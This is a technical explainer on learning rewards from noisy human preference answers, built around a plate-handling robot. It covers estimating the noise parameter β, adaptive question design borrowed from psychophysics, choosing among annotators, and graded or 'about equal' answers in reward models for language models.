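Even when the answers can eventually identify both β and the reward, learning them together can make the reward estimate worse at first. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) calls this negative interference. It occurs when an answer drawn from the true probabilities will, on average, lower the log probability the learner gives to the true reward.

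When the noise model is completely known and correct, this cannot happen on average. With an unknown β, the robot has to average its predictions over its beliefs about β, and those beliefs may be wrong. Sloman and colleagues show that

average gain = error of the robot's overall prediction − error of its prediction given the true reward

Both errors are KL divergences from the true answer probabilities. If the second is larger, the answers count against the true reward on average.

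Suppose the plate robot's user favours 8 m/s and has a β of 0.2. The robot considers favourites of 6 and 8 m/s equally likely, and assigns 90% probability to a β of 2 and 10% to a β of 0.2. It asks "6 or 4?", and the user picks 6 with 65% probability. For the first answer, the robot's overall prediction has an error of 0.25 nats, and its prediction for a user who favours 8 has an error of 0.54 nats, so the average gain is 0.25 − 0.54 = −0.29 nats. When the user picks 4, the robot treats the answer as evidence for a favourite of 6, because it expects a reliable user who favours 8 to almost never pick 4.

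The table shows the probability the robot gives to the true favourite after typical sets of answers, compared with two robots that treat β as known.

| Answers for 6 and for 4 | β fixed at 2 | β learned | β fixed at 0.2 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 and 1 | 3% | 15% | 52% |
| 13 and 7 | almost 0% | 52% | 60% |
| 129 and 71 | almost 0% | 98% | 98% |

The robot that learns β is misled at first but recovers as it discovers how noisy the user is, while the robot with the wrong fixed β never recovers. A less confident prior reduces the early error. If the two values of β start out equally likely, the probability of the true favourite after three answers is 40% instead of 15%.

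Sloman and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases of a preference model and found negative interference in 25% of them. They drew the cases from the learner's own prior, so the expected gain averaged over all the cases cannot be negative. The 25% figure does not estimate how often an unknown β would cause harm, because the nuisance parameter in that model multiplies a feature of the question instead of the whole reward difference.

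They also prove that, for any given number of answers, negative interference can be too severe for that many answers to undo. Their example is a linear regression, where the outcomes can be arbitrarily large. But a two-way answer can do only limited damage. In the plate example, the first answer can lower the log probability of the true favourite by at most 0.93 nats.

### Whether to learn β or fix it

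If the reward has a free scale and only the ranking matters, fixing β does no harm apart from its effect on the prior. Otherwise, whether to fix β or estimate it with the reward depends on the questions and how many answers the robot will get.

Suppose the user favours 6 m/s and has a β of 1, and the robot asks 100 questions, half of each kind. The table uses a large-sample approximation.

| Questions | Standard error, β known | Standard error, β learned | Bias if β is fixed at 2 |
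|---|---|---|---|
| "6 or 4?" and "8 or 6?" | 0.23 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 0 |
| "6 or 4?" and "5 or 3?" | 0.26 m/s | 0.77 m/s | −0.64 m/s |

In the first row, the questions lie on either side of the favourite. Learning β in this case doesn't reduce accuracy. A wrong β causes no bias here, but learning the right one corrects the robot's stated confidence.

In the second row, both questions lie below the favourite, so a higher favourite and a higher β have similar effects on the answers, and learning β triples the standard error. After 100 answers, the robot that wrongly fixes β at 2 still has a smaller typical error (0.65 m/s) than the robot that learns β. The robot that learns β has the smaller error after about 140 answers, or after nearly 800 if the designer's guess is only 25% too high. Guessing low does not avoid the error here, because fixing β at 0.5 raises the estimate to 7.4 m/s.

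These figures are consistent with the finding by Shejole and colleagues that joint estimation helps mainly when data are plentiful. A designer with few answers can still let the robot learn β, starting from an informative prior such as one from calibration. Twenty calibration questions with a known reward difference of 1 would reduce the standard error in the second row from 0.77 to 0.56 m/s, provided the units match. Twenty more questions of the original kinds would reduce it only to 0.71 m/s.

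## Choosing questions that reveal the noise parameters

How well the robot can learn β depends on where its questions lie. Fisher information, used earlier for the favourite speed, measures how sharply an answer discriminates between nearby values of any unknown. For β it is

information about β from one answer = p(1 − p) × (reward difference)²

When the reward difference is zero, the answers carry no information about β, so no number of them can show that the assumed β is wrong.

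Near ties also reveal little about β. Suppose the true β is 1 and the robot already knows the rewards. To estimate β with a standard error of 0.3, it needs about 25 answers to questions with log-odds of 2.4, but about 1,100 answers to questions with log-odds of 0.2.

A robot that centres every question on its latest estimate learns something about β because the estimate is never exactly right, but its errors shrink as it learns. Under the earlier straight-line approximation, and with the correct β, answer t adds information of about 1/t. The robot learns as much about β from the 100th to the 1,000th answers combined as it would from five questions with log-odds of 2.4.

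### Where each unknown shows

The table compares questions whose two speeds differ by 2 m/s, for a user with a β of 1 and a reward with a fixed scale. The first two information columns assume no lapses and give percentages of the highest value any such question can reach. The last column assumes a user who answers at random 4% of the time and gives percentages of the value for an infinitely easy question.

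| Log-odds | Share choosing the better option (no lapses) | Information about favourite speed | Information about β | Information about lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 1.54 | 82% | 58% | 79% | 5% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 31% | 100% | 15% |
| 4 | 98% | 7% | 64% | 51% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1% | 20% | 89% |

Questions with log-odds of 1.54 are the best compromise between learning the favourite speed and learning β. They are D-optimal, which means they give the smallest joint confidence region for the two unknowns. The robot has to ask half of them on each side of the favourite, for the reason given in the last section.

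To ask questions with log-odds of 1.54, the robot has to guess β, and a guess that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. If the guess is twice the true value, the questions have log-odds of 0.77 and provide 29% of the maximum information about β. If the guess is half the true value, the questions have log-odds of 3.09 and provide 91%, although they provide little information about the favourite speed.

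Detecting lapses requires much easier questions. When the reward difference is 1.54, a user with a β of 1 who never lapses is right 82% of the time, and so is a user with a β of 1.46 who answers at random 20% of the time. An easier question distinguishes them. When the reward difference is 6, the first user makes a mistake once in 400 answers and the second once in ten.

### The same problem in psychophysics

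Psychophysicists have faced this trade-off for decades. They measure a threshold, such as the faintest light a person can detect reliably, by fitting a curve with a slope and a lapse rate. The threshold corresponds to the position of the tie, and the slope to β. The match is only approximate, because many detection tasks ask which of two displays contains a signal, so the curve starts at 50% and the threshold is usually set at 75%. *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* covers closer equivalents, namely the point at which two stimuli seem equal and the smallest difference a person notices.

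Older adaptive methods estimated only the threshold and held the slope fixed. The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, keeps a joint probability distribution over threshold and slope. Before each trial, it computes the entropy that distribution would have after each possible response to each available stimulus, then presents the stimulus with the lowest expected entropy. This choice maximizes the expected information gain about both parameters together. The original method still assumes a lapse rate rather than estimating it.

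In 2001 Wichmann and Hill showed how much that assumption matters by simulating observers who lapsed and fitting curves that did not allow for lapses. They tried seven ways of spacing the stimuli. The fits underestimated the slope by up to 30%, and did so most when the stimuli included very easy ones. The bias stayed about the same size from 120 trials to 960, but the confidence intervals shrank, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval.

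Assuming a small nonzero lapse rate worked only if the assumed rate was within about one percentage point of the true rate, but one observer's fitted rate ranged from 0 to 5% across datasets. Avoiding easy trials isn't a good solution either. Wichmann and Hill point out that those trials also carry a lot of information about the curve, and they found significant threshold bias even when no trial had an expected accuracy above 80%.

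Their remedy is to fit the lapse rate within narrow limits. The fitted rate is a poor estimate, because lapses are rare and visible only on easy trials, but its only purpose is to correct the other estimates. The remedy needs data near the top of the curve. Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, warns about fitting the lapse rate without such data, which can be missing when the psi method has chosen the stimuli.

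### Psi-marginal, step by step

Prins describes two mistakes in choosing stimuli. If a method ignores the lapse rate, that rate stays uncertain, which makes the threshold and slope uncertain too. If it measures the lapse rate for its own sake, it wastes many trials. The psi-marginal method, which Prins published in 2013, measures the lapse rate only when doing so helps estimate the parameters the experimenter cares about.

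For the plate robot, with the favourite speed as the target and β and the lapse rate as nuisance parameters, it would work like this:

1. Assign a probability to every combination of favourite speed, β and lapse rate.
2. For each available question and each possible answer, calculate how probable the answer is and what the updated probabilities would be.
3. In each updated distribution, add up the probabilities of all combinations that share the same favourite speed. This removes β and the lapse rate and leaves a distribution over speeds alone.
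4. Calculate the entropy of that distribution, and average it over the answers according to their probabilities.
5. Ask the question with the lowest average entropy, then update the full distribution from step 1 with the user's answer and repeat.

Only step 3 differs from the psi method, but it can change which question is chosen. Suppose the favourite speed is either 5.5 or 6.5 m/s, β is either 0.5 or 2, all four combinations are equally likely, and there are no lapses.

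| Question (m/s) | Information gain about speed and β together | Information gain about speed alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 5 | 0.086 bits | 0.063 bits |
| 4 or 2 | 0.092 bits | 0.003 bits |

The psi method would select the question "4 or 2?". 4 is the better choice under either possible favourite, so the answer mainly shows how reliable the user is. Psi-marginal would select "7 or 5?".

The designer decides which parameters to treat as nuisances. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* lets the experimenter mark each parameter as a target, a nuisance or fixed. In a simulation by Prins, treating both slope and lapse rate as nuisances gave a more precise estimate of the threshold but a less precise estimate of the slope. A designer who wants to use the slope β later, for example to choose between annotators, should therefore make it a target.

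Psi-marginal also looks only one question ahead. Sloman and colleagues warn that a learner that always pursues its target directly can miss chances to learn a nuisance parameter, and so prolong the negative interference described earlier.

Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated tests of depth perception with 60 to 120 trials. Psi-marginal, with the slope as its nuisance parameter, was about as precise with 60 trials as the psi method was with 120. Every method assumed a lapse rate of 1.75%, while the simulated rates ranged from 0.5% to 3.5%, so the result is only weak evidence of how well psi-marginal would learn lapse rates.

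In the same simulations, estimates were badly biased when no parameter could describe the error. Some people's depth perception improves as the difference in depth grows, then gets worse. Methods that assumed steady improvement had a median threshold bias of more than 4,000% for these people. When Chopin and colleagues added a parameter for the decline, the median bias fell below 5% for every method. With psi-marginal and 120 trials, the extra parameter did not make the estimates worse for people without this decline. Reward learners could face a similar problem if people find very different options hard to compare.

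Some evidence also favors leaving the slope fixed. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* compared several Bayesian methods and found that ZEST, which estimates only the threshold, generally had the lowest bias and highest precision, as long as its assumed slope was well chosen. The paper recommends assuming a slope shallower than 60 to 80% of people's. In reward learning, this would mean assuming a β somewhat below the median.

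Chopin and colleagues, by contrast, found psi-marginal more precise than ZEST. Their ZEST assumed the shallowest slope in the simulated population, while the earlier paper tuned the slope to measurements of real people. A fixed slope may be better for a designer who has such measurements and can ask only a few questions.

A reward with several features needs a method that can vary more than one property of a question. *QUEST+* (2017) extends Bayesian adaptive testing to any number of stimulus dimensions, unknown parameters and possible responses, and like the psi method, it chooses questions by entropy. In principle it could handle feature weights, β, a lapse rate and an "about equal" answer together, but the table of probabilities would be very large. Four weights with 20 possible values each, ten values of β and five lapse rates make 8 million combinations, so a reward learner would normally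 work with a random sample of them.

### Asking the same question twice

If the noise model is correct, repeating a question is no more informative than asking a new one with the same log-odds and contrast. Repeats are useful because they test the noise without relying on the learned reward.

Suppose a robot asks a user ten questions twice each, and its model predicts that the user will choose the better option 82% of the time on each. If the errors are independent, the user should change about three answers the second time. The chance of no changes is only 3%. A user who never changes an answer but still disagrees with the model on two of the ten questions is probably not noisy. The reward may lack a feature that the user cares about, or an error may recur whenever a particular option appears, as with the draught in Benavoli's example. A robot that asked each question only once would attribute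 the disagreements to a low β.

People may also remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which makes them look more reliable than they are. The robot can reduce this effect by leaving a gap before asking the question again and swapping the order of the options.

Swapping the order also reveals a lean towards the first position. If the lean adds b to the log-odds, then among the pairs of answers that disagree,

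(picked the first position both times) / (picked the second position both times) = exp(2b)

on average. The reward difference cancels out, so the ratio is the same for easy and hard questions. With b = 0.4 it is 2.2. Near ties produce the most changed answers, and are therefore the best questions to repeat for this purpose, although they reveal nothing about β.

### Questions with known answers

A catch question is one whose answer the designer already knows, such as whether the robot should put a plate down gently or drop it. The options differ so much in reward that a wrong answer is almost certainly a lapse. Calibration questions also have known answers, but their options differ only moderately in reward, and they measure β instead.

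*Psychophysics with children* used catch trials to measure inattention in a speed-judgment task. Children aged 6 to 9 made more catch errors than adults and made them throughout the session, which is a reason to spread catch questions out instead of putting them all at the start. People with more catch errors generally had higher estimated thresholds. Lapses inflated these estimates more when they came straight from an adaptive procedure than when the researchers fitted a curve to all the answers afterwards.

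A handful of catch questions can expose only severe inattention. Someone who lapses 4% of the time gets 2% of them wrong and has an 82% chance of passing ten in a row. Someone who lapses 40% of the time still has an 11% chance. The designer can estimate the lapse rate better by pooling catch answers over many sessions. Prins similarly recommends fitting one lapse rate to all of an observer's data in psychophysics, which makes the estimate more reliable and less biased.

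Catch questions can also test assumptions about attention. Merker and colleagues set β to zero for every feature the robot has told the user to ignore. The robot could test this by telling the user to consider only the mug's distance from a person, then showing two routes that differ only in their distance from the laptop. A user who follows the instruction has no reason to prefer either route. If the user picks the route further from the laptop five times out of five, which would happen by chance 3% of the time, β for laptop distance is probably not zero.

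### Which annotator to ask

When several annotators share a reward, the robot can choose who answers as well as what to ask. A less reliable person is sometimes the better choice, because the robot infers the size of a reward difference from people's mistakes. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues give an example where option A is slightly better than B, and only a teacher who sometimes picks B reveals that the gap is small.

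The information one answer provides about a reward difference is β² × p(1 − p). The table gives this value for two annotators.

| Reward difference | Annotator with β = 0.8 | Annotator with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.0011 |

For a large reward difference, the noisy annotator is 44 times as informative as the reliable one, because the reliable one almost never makes a mistake. The formula treats β and the reward difference symmetrically, so information again peaks at log-odds of 2.4. The most informative annotator for a given pair therefore has a β of 2.4 divided by the reward difference.

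Barnett and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that draws a random pair of options and calculates, for each teacher, the expected error of the learned reward after one more answer. It asks the teacher with the lowest expected error, updates its beliefs, and repeats the process until the entropy of those beliefs falls below a threshold. The researchers do not score teachers by volume removal because a higher β always removes more volume, even when it does not make the beliefs more accurate.

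They tested the algorithm on simulated restaurant preferences with three features and 21 teachers, whose βs were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, it learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most rational teacher, asking a random one, or always asking the teacher with a β of 1. It began with reliable teachers, who quickly showed which options were better, then moved to noisier ones to learn how much better those options were.

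The simulation favoured noisy teachers. With its weights and features, the typical reward difference between two restaurants was about 30, so even a teacher with a β of 1 would almost never make a mistake. The algorithm also could not choose which pairs to ask about. A robot that can choose them should usually give the reliable teacher a harder question, because when two options have nearly equal rewards, the information in an answer rises with the square of β.

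The method also assumes that the robot has the correct β for every teacher, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot's estimate of a teacher's β is twice the true value, the reward differences it learns from that teacher will be half their true size, as with a single user.

One of the rules mentioned earlier for choosing a question and an annotator together uses D-optimal design. Liu and colleagues note that many methods assume an annotator is equally reliable on every topic. Using estimated βs creates a further risk. An annotator who makes a few unlucky mistakes early on may never be asked again, and the robot then can't correct its estimate. Asking every annotator a few of the same questions from time to time would prevent this.

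### A schedule of 60 questions

Suppose the plate robot has 60 questions for a user who favours 6 m/s and has a β of 1. Each question, apart from the catch questions, compares two speeds 2 m/s apart, in random order. The table shows the Fisher information from each part, assuming no lapses and accurate placement.

| Part | Questions | Information about favourite speed | Information about β |
|---|---|---|---|
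| Opening: "3 or 1?", "5 or 3?", "7 or 5?" and "9 or 7?", twice each | 8 | 0.96 | 2.25 |
| Near ties, centred on the current estimate | 24 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Clear preferences: "5.5 or 3.5?" and "8.5 or 6.5?", or close variants | 12 | 1.79 | 4.03 |
| Repeats of eight clear preferences, in reverse order | 8 | 1.19 | 2.68 |
| Catch questions, spread through the session | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 9.94 | 8.96 |

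The standard errors are 1 divided by the square root of each total, or 0.32 m/s for the favourite speed and 0.33 for β. If all 60 questions were ties, the standard error for the favourite speed would be 0.26 m/s, but the robot would learn nothing about β. The schedule locates the favourite speed about as precisely as 40 ties would, so it uses the equivalent of 20 questions to get the other information.

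The robot uses its opening questions to find the right region, so that it can place the later ones. The opening questions also cover a wide range of log-odds, which shows early on if β is far from the designer's guess.

**Near ties** provide most of the precision about speed and, as explained earlier, tolerate a moderately wrong β and occasional lapses.

**Clear preferences** provide most of the information about β. Together with the repeats and opening questions, they would show that an assumed β of 2 is wrong, because it is three standard errors from the truth. An assumed β of 1.5 is only one and a half standard errors from the truth and could easily go undetected. If β matters more than the favourite speed, the designer can replace the 24 ties with clear preferences, which would reduce the standard error of β to 0.24 but raise that of the favourite speed to 0.36 m/s.

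**Reversed repeats** add as much information about β as new clear preferences would, and they test whether the errors are independent. The robot should expect two or three changed answers out of eight. There is a 6% chance that none change, so seeing no changes is a reason to look for a missing feature but doesn't prove one exists. Two or three changed answers are too few to measure a bias towards the option shown first.

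Catch questions identify users who are barely paying attention. Someone who answers half the questions at random has a 10% chance of passing all eight. One failure is weak evidence of inattention, since a user who lapses 4% of the time has a 15% chance of failing at least one. A user who lapses 20% of the time has a 43% chance of passing all eight, and the undetected lapses would make β look too low, so the robot should still allow for lapses when it fits its model to the answers.

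When several annotators share a reward, each would need the clear preferences, repeats and catch questions, because each has a separate β and lapse rate. The near ties could go mainly to whoever proves most reliable.

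## Strength ratings, confidence reports and "about equal" answers

The robot learns nothing about β from the 24 near ties in that schedule because the user can give only two answers. Adding a third answer, "about equal", could change this. When two speeds are almost equally good, a reliable user will often choose "about equal", while a noisy user will often wrongly perceive a difference and choose one of the speeds. Graded answers at near ties can therefore be evidence of noise, but only if the robot knows how people decide which answer to give.

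### One question with two, three or five answers

The model that Bıyık and colleagues use for "about equal" answers is the same as the model of ties used by Liu, Ge and Zhu, with θ = exp(δ), where δ is the indifference threshold. For a reward difference of d,

P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d))

The same model describes a person who forms an impression of the reward difference, with a random logistic error, and answers "about equal" when the impression falls between −δ and δ. Extra thresholds allow extra answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply this ordered-threshold model to language-model rewards. For any threshold t,

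P(impression is above t) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − d))

The probability of an answer is the value of this formula at the lower edge of the answer's band minus the value at the upper edge.

Suppose the plate robot starts with its four equally likely candidates and asks "6 or 4?". With three possible answers, the thresholds are −1 and 1, and with five, they are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The table shows the robot's beliefs about the favourite speed after each answer.

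| Answer | 2 m/s | 4 m/s | 6 m/s | 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6" (two answers allowed) | 2% | 13% | 37% | 48% |
| "6 is better" (three allowed) | 1% | 8% | 33% | 58% |
| "About equal" (three or five allowed) | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| "6 is slightly better" (five allowed) | 2% | 12% | 43% | 43% |
| "6 is much better" (five allowed) | 0.4% | 3% | 19% | 78% |

If the thresholds are right, the question's expected information gain rises from 0.44 bits with two answer options to 0.56 with three and 0.63 with five.

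In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, offering "about equal" as a third answer reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. It also stopped volume removal from giving identical options the top score. When the robot ignored the "about equal" answers, it learned more slowly in three of four tasks, so the benefit came partly from the answers themselves and not only from avoiding forced guesses. The third answer still helped when each simulated user had a different δ between 0 and 2 and the robot knew only that δ was not negative. However, the simulated users followed the model exactly, and the paper's study with real people did not offer the "about equal" answer.

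### Is the threshold an amount of reward or an amount of noise?

Bıyık and colleagues suggest adding β to their model by multiplying every reward by it, which leaves δ unchanged. At an exact tie, the probability of "about equal" then depends only on δ, so with δ = 1 it is 46% for both reliable and noisy users. The threshold δ is in noise units, so in this model people answer "about equal" when the difference they see is small compared with their own uncertainty.

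People might instead answer "about equal" whenever the difference in reward seems smaller than some fixed amount t. Then δ equals β × t, and the answers at a tie do depend on β. With t = 1, the user answers "about equal" at a tie 15% of the time if β is 0.3, 46% if it is 1 and 91% if it is 3.

For one user with a constant β, these are the same model with different parameters. They differ when β varies. In Xing's example, a 57% majority could come from a small, obvious difference or a large one that is hard to notice. The table shows the percentages of "first", "about equal" and "second" answers in each case.

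| Cause of the 57% majority | Threshold of 1 in reward units | Threshold of 1 in noise units |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 0.3, β = 1 | 33%, 45%, 21% | 33%, 45%, 21% |
| Difference of 3, β = 0.1 | 55%, 5%, 40% | 33%, 45%, 21% |

An "about equal" answer would resolve the ambiguity that Xing found in bare choices if people set their thresholds for it in reward units, but it would not help at all if they set them in noise units. Asking "How much better is it?" may encourage people to think in reward units, and "How sure are you?" in noise units, but neither wording guarantees this.

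Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) built a version of DPO for each interpretation in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. Both versions require a larger reward difference when annotators state a stronger preference, and both learn a noise scale for each prompt. Neither version was consistently better on a 1-billion-parameter language model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the reward-unit version beat ordinary DPO slightly more often than the other version did in both evaluations (59% against 55%, and 56% against 53%), but the confidence intervals overlapped. They had fitted the noise scale using the reward-unit formula, which may have favoured that version.

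### Do strength labels say anything about the reward?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets in which people compare chatbot answers on a seven-point scale. They learned the thresholds from the data instead of setting them by hand. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors on the RewardBench test, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. The advantage over simpler ways of using the strength labels was less consistent. The ordered-threshold model with symmetric thresholds had the best RewardBench average in three of six combinations of dataset and language model.

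The paper also reports that the average size of the errors fell by 87%, from 3.8 to 0.5 units of reward. But the ordered-threshold method penalises large thresholds, which tends to shrink the reward scale, so the two figures may not be in comparable units.

In another test, the model predicted the exact strength label for 30% of held-out comparisons, against 16% for the best ordinary reward model with thresholds fitted after training. Two of the three models fitted this way scored below 14%, worse than always guessing the most common of the seven labels. The fitting procedure may therefore have been poor, in which case the test understates what calibration after training can do.

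Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, argue that strength labels can make a ranking worse. In their model, the reward difference affects which option a person prefers but not how strongly they say they prefer it, so the strength label is pure noise. An algorithm that ranks options by adding up the ratings then learns the correct order more slowly than one that counts each answer as a win or loss. If people say "slightly" (scored 1) and "much" (scored 2) equally often, for example, adding up the scores for close pairs slows learning as much as discarding 10% of the answers.

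The result depends on that assumption and on adding up the ratings. A maximum-likelihood fit of the same model would ignore the strength labels and lose no information. The ordered-threshold model makes the opposite assumption. In the five-answer example above, 57% of the answers in favour of 6 m/s are "much better" when the true difference is 3, but only 24% when it is 1. Xu and colleagues support their model with data from basketball, film ratings and chatbot comparisons, in which extreme outcomes are rarer than mild ones, but this pattern is compatible with either assumption.

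Khorasani and colleagues' audit of HelpSteer3 is more relevant. For each comparison with at least three ratings, they held out one annotator's rating and kept the case only if the others all preferred the same answer. They then checked whether the held-out annotator preferred it too.

| Average strength stated by the other annotators (1 to 3) | Ratings set aside | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
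| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger ratings predicted more agreement, which was 3.65 percentage points higher in the top group than in the bottom group (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). If strength were pure noise, as Xu and colleagues assume, the groups should not differ.

However, it is suspicious that 3,929 human judgments contain no disagreements. Filtering could produce this result, and the audit does not rule that out. Suppose a dataset's creators dropped every comparison whose ratings were more than two points apart. A dissenting rating of −1 could then survive only where all the other ratings were +1, so every disagreement would fall in the bottom group.

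Khorasani and colleagues stress that the association, even if real, cannot distinguish a large reward difference from low noise, because either would make annotators agree more often. Either would also lead to stronger ratings if people set their thresholds in noise units. The audit measures neither quantity independently.

### Sliders and stated confidence

A slider lets people give still finer answers. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, assume that a person without noise would set it at

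reading = reward difference / (α × largest possible difference)

with a limit of 1 for a strong preference in one direction and −1 in the other. The saturation parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the largest possible difference at which the person moves the slider all the way. Real readings also contain a bell-shaped error with standard deviation σ.

Users with different preferences and different values of α can give the same slider reading. On "6 or 4?", a slider with steps of 0.1 would read 0.2 both for a user who favours 6 m/s with α = 0.5 and for one who favours 8 m/s with α = 1. The robot therefore has to learn α along with the reward. Asking "9 or 7?" would separate these two users, because the first would move the slider well towards 7 and the second would leave it in the middle.

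In a driving simulation, sliders raised the similarity between the learned and true weights from 0.77 to 0.86 after 20 questions, where 1 is a perfect match. Wilde and colleagues also ran two studies in which 32 people in total taught a robot how to serve a drink. After ten questions, robots that learned from sliders predicted people's later answers better than robots that learned from three-way choices. Those later answers were also slider readings, so part of the improvement may have come from learning how each person used the slider. People did not rate the resulting motions significantly higher, and they found sliders slightly harder to use.

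Wilde and colleagues used σ = 0.1 in simulation but set it to 0.35 for the studies, based on pilot trials with people. When the noise-free reading is 0.2, the slider lands on the correct side 98% of the time with σ = 0.1, but only 72% of the time with σ = 0.35. They suspect that the high value means their model of slider use is wrong, and propose that future systems learn σ during the session.

**Stated confidence** measures the reward difference relative to the person's noise. Under the logistic model, someone who correctly reports being 73% sure has told the robot that the log-odds of the choice are 1. This helps the robot learn the reward, because one answer gives information that would otherwise take many repeated choices. But it gives only the product of β and the reward difference.

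The confidence report also has to be accurate. If a user reports being 90% sure but is right 73% of the time, a robot that uses the reported figure will infer log-odds of 2.2 instead of 1. If the user is overconfident by the same factor on every question, this only rescales the reward. If the user is more overconfident on some kinds of question than others, the proportions of the reward also change. Confidence that has no relation to accuracy is worse, because the robot then gives extra weight to some mistakes at random.

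Repeating questions provides a check on how often someone is right. If errors are independent, someone who is right 90% of the time should give the same answer twice on 82% of repeats, while someone who is right 73% of the time should do so on 61%.

Language models used in place of human judges have a similar problem. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) compared the probabilities stated by Gemma-2-9B with how often a stronger model, playing varied personas, preferred each answer. Gemma's average calibration error was 12 percentage points. Training it with a reward for accurate probabilities reduced the error to 9 points.

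### Thresholds that differ between people

A wrong threshold can distort the reward as much as a wrong β can. Suppose the plate robot assumes a threshold of 1 for "about equal", but a user who favours 6 m/s is slower to commit, with a threshold of 2. Given unlimited answers to "6 or 4?", the estimate converges on 5.5 m/s, the same error as assuming twice the true β with two-way answers. The error disappears when the user values both options equally, provided the threshold is the same in both directions. If the user is quicker to call the first option better than to call the second better, the bias is the same kind as that from a lean towards the first position.

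The robot can learn the threshold from the user's answers, since three possible answers give it two percentages to fit instead of one. With many annotators, each would need separate thresholds, and these can drift if someone starts using "much better" more freely during a session. Afsharrad and colleagues found that moving labels by one level barely affected their reward models, even when they moved every label. One set of learned thresholds can correct for a change that affects everyone alike, but not for opposite changes in different annotators or a change partway through one annotator's work.

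*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) avoids thresholds by using only the order of the strengths each annotator reports. Suppose one annotator calls a difference of 0.6 "clear" and a difference of 0.2 "slight", while another calls 3.5 "clear" and 2.5 "slight". Pooling the labels would make 0.6 look larger than 2.5. Ranking each annotator's labels separately shows only that 0.6 is larger than 0.2 and 3.5 is larger than 2.5. If an annotator's use of the scale drifts, the designer can rank within each session instead.

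For two comparisons by the same annotator, the method maximises

P(ranking) = [exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1)] × [exp(d₂) / (exp(d₂) + 1)]

where d₁ is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one in the stronger preference, and d₂ is the same for the weaker preference. Each 1 in the denominators stands for an imaginary comparison with a difference of zero. It comes last in every ranking, which pushes the learned differences to be positive. With only one comparison, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

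Suppose the plate robot's user clearly prefers 7 m/s to 9 and slightly prefers 6 m/s to 4. A favourite speed of 6 m/s gives reward differences of 2 and 1 for these choices, and a favourite of 7 m/s gives 1 and 2, so under the logistic model the choices alone are equally probable for either favourite. Adding the information that the first preference is stronger favours 6 m/s by 2.3 to 1.

On synthetic data, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as many comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested three measures of strength on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, with four judgments for each comparison. They trained each model 30 times and scored it on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models:

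- **Stated strength**, either "slight" or "clear", improved the score by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).
- **Agreement** among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points.
- **Response time** performed poorly, possibly because annotators also had to give ratings and reasons while the clock was running.

Strength labels may still be useful despite the weak result for stated strength. The labels had only two levels, so an annotator's comparisons could be ranked only when their labels differed, and one label was much more common than the other. The method also discards ties, so it loses the evidence in "about equal" answers. The seven-level labels in HelpSteer2 may have carried more information.

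Agreement, the most successful measure, is a count of repeated choices rather than a self-report, so it depends on the reward difference, the annotators' noise and any real differences in taste. It also requires several people to judge each pair.

Ranking makes β harder to estimate. The formula contains no separate β and assumes that errors in the order of strengths are the same size as errors in the choices. Discarding the thresholds keeps differences in scale use from affecting the reward, but those thresholds could have served as a unit of measurement.

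### Equal options and incomparable options

Someone may also answer "about equal" because each option is better in a different way. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* by Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) adds a fourth answer, "incomparable", for this case. The model gives each answer a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. With two objectives, whose reward differences are d₁ and d₂, the scores are:

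| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Second is better | −(d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| About equal | a |
| Incomparable | b + c × \|d₁ − d₂\|/√2 |

The constants a and b set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and c sets how sensitive the person is to conflict between the objectives. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model becomes the statistician Roger Davidson's 1970 model of ties, which is similar to the "about equal" model above.

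Suppose a fast motion is better than a slow one by 4 on speed and worse by 2 on safety, with a = 0.5, b = −1 and c = 1. The fast motion is better by 2 in total, but the user answers "incomparable" 84% of the time and "about equal" 5%. If "about equal" is the only neutral answer offered and the user gives it in both cases, the robot will infer that the options are nearly tied. Of the few answers that state a preference, 88% favour the fast motion.

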